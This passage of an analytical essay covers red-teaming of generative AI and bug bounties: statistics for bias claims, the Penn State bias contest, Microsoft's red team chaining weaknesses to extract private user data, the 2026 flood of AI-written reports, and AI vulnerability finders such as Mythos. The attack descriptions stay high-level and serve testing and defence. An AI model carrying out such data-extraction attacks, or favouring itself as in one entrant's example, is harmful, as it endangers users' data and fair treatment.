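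*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's internal red team found an outdated video component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Bias seldom has such a simple fix. Hoodlet argues that hidden instructions cannot remove a bias the model has learned from its training data, and that curating the data is slow and expensive. His medical example, in which the model favoured young men despite a request for diversity, is consistent with this, though a single case cannot prove it.

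### How much evidence a claim of bias needs

Dave Gerry, Bugcrowd's chief executive, told Harris about a customer that was using AI in recruitment. Suppose, as an invented example, that such a model shortlists 60 of 100 CVs under one set of names and 48 of 100 comparable CVs under another. The gap is 12 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

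√(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100 + 0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 points. Testing four times as many CVs halves it.

| CVs in each set | Shortlisted | Gap | Standard error | Chance of so large a gap without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 and 48 | 12 points | 7 points | about 9% |
| 400 | 240 and 192 | 12 points | 3.5 points | less than 0.1% |

With 100 CVs in each set, the gap may well be due to chance, but with 400 it is strong evidence that the model treats the two sets differently.

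A careful tester can use fewer CVs by running the same 100 under both sets of names and looking only at those whose result changes. If 12 change and all of them do better under the first set, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 2,000. If 30 do better under the first set and 18 under the second, the gap is still 12 points, but the evidence is weak again.

A prize makes it harder to tell bias from chance. Someone who tries ten pairs of name sets on an unbiased model, with 100 CVs in each set, should expect about one gap of 12 points or more, and will naturally report that one. Triage staff therefore need to repeat the reported comparison on new CVs, not just check the tester's figures.

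Hoodlet knew he needed repetition, and recorded the model choosing the same three people out of five ten times in a row. He calculated that this would happen by chance less than 0.06% of the time, though the figure would be about one in a billion if every possible trio were equally likely. Ruling out chance doesn't establish bias, because the model might have been choosing the three best candidates or the first three on the list, and language models often give the same answer to a repeated question. Swapping a single characteristic between otherwise identical candidates is a much better test, and Hoodlet also describes holding most factors constant and changing one.

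Bias is a difference in how a model treats one group and another, so one rejected CV usually can't prove it the way one working exploit proves that a program has a vulnerability. But if a model writes that it rejected a woman because she was pregnant, a judge hardly needs a second example to see a problem.

### What a university crowd and a company team found

In autumn 2023, Penn State University held a bias contest for its students and staff. *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2024) reports that 52 people submitted 75 valid prompts over 20 days, most of them tried on ChatGPT. Entrants provided a screenshot as evidence for each prompt. They found models assuming that engineers were men and assigning dishwashing to women. Some entrants had a broader idea of bias than the Pentagon did. One asked a model whether to hire an undergraduate or a language model for data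 analysis, and thought its choice of the language model showed an unjustified preference for itself. The published version, *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025), sorts the reproducible biases into eight categories.

The researchers recognised that a single screenshot might be a fluke, so they rewrote 66 of the prompts in a standard form and ran each one 20 times on each of nine models. They counted 53 (80%) as reproducible, but their threshold was lenient. An open-ended prompt passed if any of the nine models gave one biased answer. For a choice between two options, at least one model had to favour one of them by more than 40 percentage points. A model that chose between them at random would do that about 4% of the time, so with nine such models roughly a third of these prompts would pass by chance.

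Chance does not explain all of the researchers' results. Their polarisation score is the average gap between the two options' shares, and choosing by coin toss would give about 0.18. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.74 and GPT-4o mini 0.69, so these models had strong, consistent preferences, though not necessarily unfair ones. Llama 2 scored only 0.01, and the researchers took the Llama family's low scores to mean that it was less susceptible to bias. But 0.01 is too low to come from random choice. The model may have been picking whichever option came first, which would produce a nearly even split because the researchers swapped the order for half the runs.

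Microsoft's team had much more time and better access. By October 2024 it had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. In one, it tested an image generator for gender bias using ordinary prompts that didn't specify anyone's sex, such as a secretary talking to a boss. The testers ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. Fifty images are enough to reveal a heavy skew, but a 60–40 split could easily be chance. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four of the images but don't give the totals.

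The team also attacked whole products, and in one operation it combined several weaknesses to extract private user data. Penn State's entrants, using public tools in a contest about bias, had little chance to find an attack like that. But Bullwinkel and colleagues see a need for testers from more cultures and language backgrounds, and ask whether open red-teaming initiatives could supply them. Their view is useful support for Ellis's case because their company already employs a large red team.

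| Exercise | Testers | Target | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon bias bounty | US public, with 35 places in the final | One unnamed open-source model | The winner's examples, no totals |
| Pentagon medical test | More than 200 clinicians and analysts | Three unnamed models | More than 800 potential problems |
| Penn State contest | 52 students and staff | Public AI tools | 53 of 66 prompts reproduced |
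| Microsoft red team | Employees, with outside specialists for some subjects | More than 100 Microsoft products | Selected cases, no overall count |

These exercises cannot show whether a crowd or an internal team is better at finding bias. The testers worked on different systems, with different access and different ideas of what counted as a finding, and Microsoft chose which of its cases to publish. In a fair trial, a crowd and an internal team would test the same product for the same number of paid hours, and judges would grade the reports without knowing who had sent them.

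## The flood of AI-written reports in 2026

Any open programme needs skilled people to judge what outsiders send in, and in 2026 many programmes did not have enough. Ellis told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that he had predicted this a year earlier. His explanation, given in October, is that AI lets people write and send a report for almost nothing, so they lose little if it is wrong, and that it has also made real flaws much easier to find. He loosely estimates that valid and worthless reports have both increased tenfold.

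People were trying to cheat bug bounties long before chatbots. Ellis told Open Source Security that Bugcrowd was receiving doctored screenshots of flaws by 2014 or 2015. This didn't surprise him, since a bounty invites people to break things and some will try to exploit the bounty itself. Other bad reports come from honest beginners, whom he rates 12 out of 10 for enthusiasm and 3 out of 10 for usefulness.

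Staff can close obvious junk quickly, but a plausible false report takes a skilled person an hour to disprove. Ellis still defends Bugcrowd's rule of avoiding false negatives almost no matter what it takes, adding that the next person to find a dismissed flaw may not report it. But the rule requires staff to give every plausible report the benefit of the doubt, which is practical only while plausible false reports are rare.

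Triage staff may have their own reasons for caution. In a July 2025 post, lcamtuf, a security engineer who helped start Google's bug bounty, observed that companies increasingly outsource triage to people who are not highly paid and do not know the systems well, and who therefore have a strong incentive to be cautious.

### Microsoft's queue

Ellis relays some figures from a talk that Joe Miller gave at the Offensive AI Con conference about running Microsoft's queue. Submissions had risen tenfold, to about 10,000 a month. The share with "nothing to fix" had peaked at 42% and since fallen to 24%. An engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported flaw did not exist. At one hour each, the empty reports take

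0.24 × 10,000 = 2,400 hours a month,

or full-time work for about 15 people.

| | Reports a month | "Nothing to fix" | Hours spent disproving them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1,000 | 42% | 420 |
| Microsoft's recent figures | 10,000 | 24% | 2,400 |

The first row combines the old volume with the peak rate. Ellis does not say how many reports Microsoft received when the rate peaked, so the row only illustrates how the work can grow nearly sixfold while the average report gets better. The figures are also second-hand, although Microsoft had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much of its engineers' time is wasted.

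The other 76%, or 7,600 reports a month, may be the heavier burden. Even if many are duplicates, somebody has to match them up, rank them and get the flaws fixed. Microsoft evidently still finds outsiders worth paying. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, an average of about $35,600 each.

### Who should be allowed to submit

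Ellis accepts part of the blame. He says the industry he helped build sold security to customers who did not really care about it. They could not easily tell good testing from bad, so the platforms competed on the number of reports. This reduced their profit on each report, which they made up for by producing even more. Ellis says AI then arrived "with a tanker of fuel" and increased the number further.

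Many programmes have responded by limiting AI-assisted reports, restricting people with weak records or allowing each person only one open report at a time. Ellis accepts such limits as a stopgap but thinks they are wrong as a lasting policy. A flaw is a risk no matter who finds it, and turning the finder away doesn't ease the shortage of people to check and fix it. He would rather educate researchers and give them better tools for checking their own work. He told Open Source Security that closing a programme and assuming the research will stop is "ostrich risk management".

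The strongest case for limits comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026 after months of junk reports. In March the project began taking reports through HackerOne again, without paying for them. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the worthless AI reports had stopped and that both volume and quality had risen. Ellis agrees that removing the money helped, because it changed who bothered to submit reports, but he also credits better models. Both changes happened within a few months, so one cannot tell from curl's experience how much each contributed.

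The reports improved, but by October each one was taking hours or days to assess, and the better ones took longest, according to the slides in Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. AI was great at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug endangered anyone's security. Many reports were duplicates because several people had run the same tools. This supports the warning by Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, about shared blind spots, and it weakens the case for having many people look for bugs.

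Large companies have pulled back too. Google temporarily stopped paying for reports on its open-source software because its staff could not keep up, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). GitHub split its bug bounty into public and private programs, as Hale describes in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026).

Bugcrowd itself has restricted submissions. Its *sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* describes a three-week period in which the company's triage queue grew by 334%, almost entirely from poor reports. In March 2026, two months after Ellis's last operational role there ended, the company introduced permanent bans for mass submission. Anyone who sends ten invalid reports in a row now faces a 30-day suspension and an identity check. Bugcrowd also limits how many reports new researchers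 can send. It compares these measures to the defences that kept email usable despite spam. It does not ban the use of AI, partly because nobody can reliably detect it.

The ten-report rule separates careless senders from careful ones fairly well. If each report is right or wrong independently of the others, someone who is right 1% of the time has a 90% chance of getting the first ten all wrong, while someone who is right half the time has about a one in a thousand chance. But a beginner who is right one time in five still has an 11% chance of being suspended after ten reports, even though they are likely to find real flaws later.

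Limits can also shut out experts. According to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026), researchers at the security company Bynario complained to the *Financial Times* that a new Apple policy had held up their reports of dozens of flaws, including a serious one in macOS. Bynario has an interest in the matter, but its complaint describes the harm Ellis predicts. Closing a bounty doesn't necessarily stop the reports either. In *The next circle of security hell*, Górny (2026), a Gentoo Linux developer, complains that people keep sending them to projects that no longer pay.

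The two sides are closer than they sound. Ellis thinks every organisation should be willing to hear about its flaws, but he doesn't think every organisation should run a public bounty. Stopping payment, as curl did, is compatible with that view. Bugcrowd's proposal is also compatible with it. Under the proposal, people would review a report only if it came with a reproducible demonstration or its claims had been checked automatically in some way. A newcomer who has found a real flaw can usually meet that requirement. A cap on newcomers is harder to defend, because it delays their good reports as well as their bad ones.

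Programmes could also make checking cheaper. Kakavas's *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI agent that triages reports for the software company Elastic at about $2 each. It matched human decisions on 85% of 3,300 real reports. At Microsoft's volume, a similar agent would cost about $20,000 a month and disagree with human staff on about 1,500 reports. Forwarding reports that staff would have rejected would lose the company some time, but rejecting reports they would have accepted is the mistake Bugcrowd built its queues to prevent.

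### Reports about how models behave

These figures cover flaws in ordinary software. No comparable figures have been found for reports about AI models' behaviour, so applying the lessons to bias or dangerous answers requires some inference.

Reports are also easy to produce in AI red-teaming, as the judges at the 2024 DEF CON challenge found when they offered $50 for single failures. Bugcrowd argues that the same problem affects any system in which people check plausible text by hand. It cites estimates that AI invented 2–6% of the citations in new conference papers, and it points to court filings that relied on nonexistent cases.

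The estimate of an hour per report may not apply to reports about AI models. Staff can automatically rerun a reported prompt a hundred times and count how often the model repeats its answer, which should make some claims quicker to check than a complicated software flaw. They still have to decide whether the answer is harmful. Stenberg can reject a false report about curl by showing that the function it names does not exist, but checking a doubtful claim of bias requires a new comparison across many cases. Checking a report that a model revealed a planted card number probably takes less than an hour, while checking one that it undervalues older job applicants probably takes longer.

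The rule against false negatives also needs adjusting. If a model invents legal cases in one answer out of ten, dismissing one report of it does little harm, because other testers will soon report the same weakness. The model's owner could check a random sample of these reports to estimate the failure rate. Sampling would be reckless for reports that a model gave usable help with a biological weapon, because missing a single real case could do enormous harm. The owner might need separate queues for common failures and for rare, dangerous ones. Most software bounties separate the two only roughly, through severity ratings.

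### When AI does the searching

Ellis (2026), in *Dichotomies*, expects AI to play a key part in securing the internet, but he thinks companies will still need a crowd to look for flaws even if AI can find them by itself: "It still takes a crowd". He argues that finding a flaw and exploiting it take very different skills. Attackers also use misplaced passwords, bad configuration and misplaced trust between systems, which he considers easier to attack than faulty code and harder to fix at scale. A model that reads only the source code will miss many of these, though an agent with access to the running system might find them.

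Bugcrowd now sells both AI and human testing. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026) describes a product, released to early customers in July, whose AI agents continuously attack a customer's public web applications and provide reproducible proof of each flaw they find. The customer can call in human testers for systems that need closer study. Braden Russell, Bugcrowd's chief technology officer, said the company's researchers uncover flaws that AI "simply can't find", including zero-days and errors in business logic.

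Russell is wrong about zero-days. Burke (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* that Anthropic's Mythos model found 90 critical flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint in April alone, along with 141 that Microsoft classed as important. The model found them faster than Microsoft's engineers could patch them.

The claim about business logic is more plausible. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Sprague gives the example of a refund process that a customer can abuse. Every line of code may work as its author intended, so a tester has to understand what the business meant to allow. Sprague thinks AI strengthens the crowd model while making routine finds worth less, and would not predict how long the human advantage will last. HackerOne's payouts rose 26% year on year in the first half of 2026, which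 shows that customers are still paying for what the crowd finds, but not whether people or their AI tools found it. Sprague also has the same commercial interest in crowds as Bugcrowd.

Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, takes nearly the opposite view. Valsorda used to lead the security team for the Go programming language and taught new members that they owed outside reporters a prompt reply and public credit, because reporters offered rare insight and kept it confidential until a fix was ready. Valsorda argues that language models are now as good as almost any researcher, so maintainers can get the same insight by running one themselves. An inbox of outside reports is about as noisy as the model's own output, and strangers cannot help sort it because the maintainers have no reason to trust their judgement.

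The public record of one large AI search supports Valsorda about where the shortage lies. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos to look for flaws in important software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis of its results by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck:

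| Glasswing findings at 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Total claimed | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates in the ledger | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings, the ledger contains 5,276 entries, and maintainers have fixed about 4% of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the total grew by 11,813 between 8 September and 2 November, while the number of fixes grew by 15. Anthropic says it is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", and has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk.

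The 217 fixes understate what the project has achieved. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits anything that partners such as Microsoft patch in their own products. Anthropic also added well over half of the ledger's entries after early September, so maintainers have had little time to deal with them. VulnCheck, which sells security services, has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

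The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are true positives. By early November, Stenberg had judged 25 of its reports on curl and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. The other six were of low severity. Experts have searched curl's code unusually thoroughly, so reports on other projects may be more accurate, but the gap is large enough to matter.

Careful preparation can produce much better results. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how a Microsoft team used AI to look for flaws in the core of Linux. Its 59 reports led to 38 accepted fixes (64%), and the team demonstrated eight ways to take full control of a machine. The team sent far fewer reports than Anthropic and presumably chose them with care.

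Even a good fix takes time to reach users. Ellis told Open Source Security that when the curl project fixes a flaw, every company whose product contains curl has to test that the new version doesn't break anything. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Having more people or AI tools search for flaws cannot make fixes reach users sooner.

A company could test whether it still needs a crowd by running the best available models on its product first, then paying outsiders only for flaws the models missed. For that product, Ellis and Sprague are right if skilled people keep earning good rewards on those terms, and Valsorda is right if generous rewards bring in almost nothing new.
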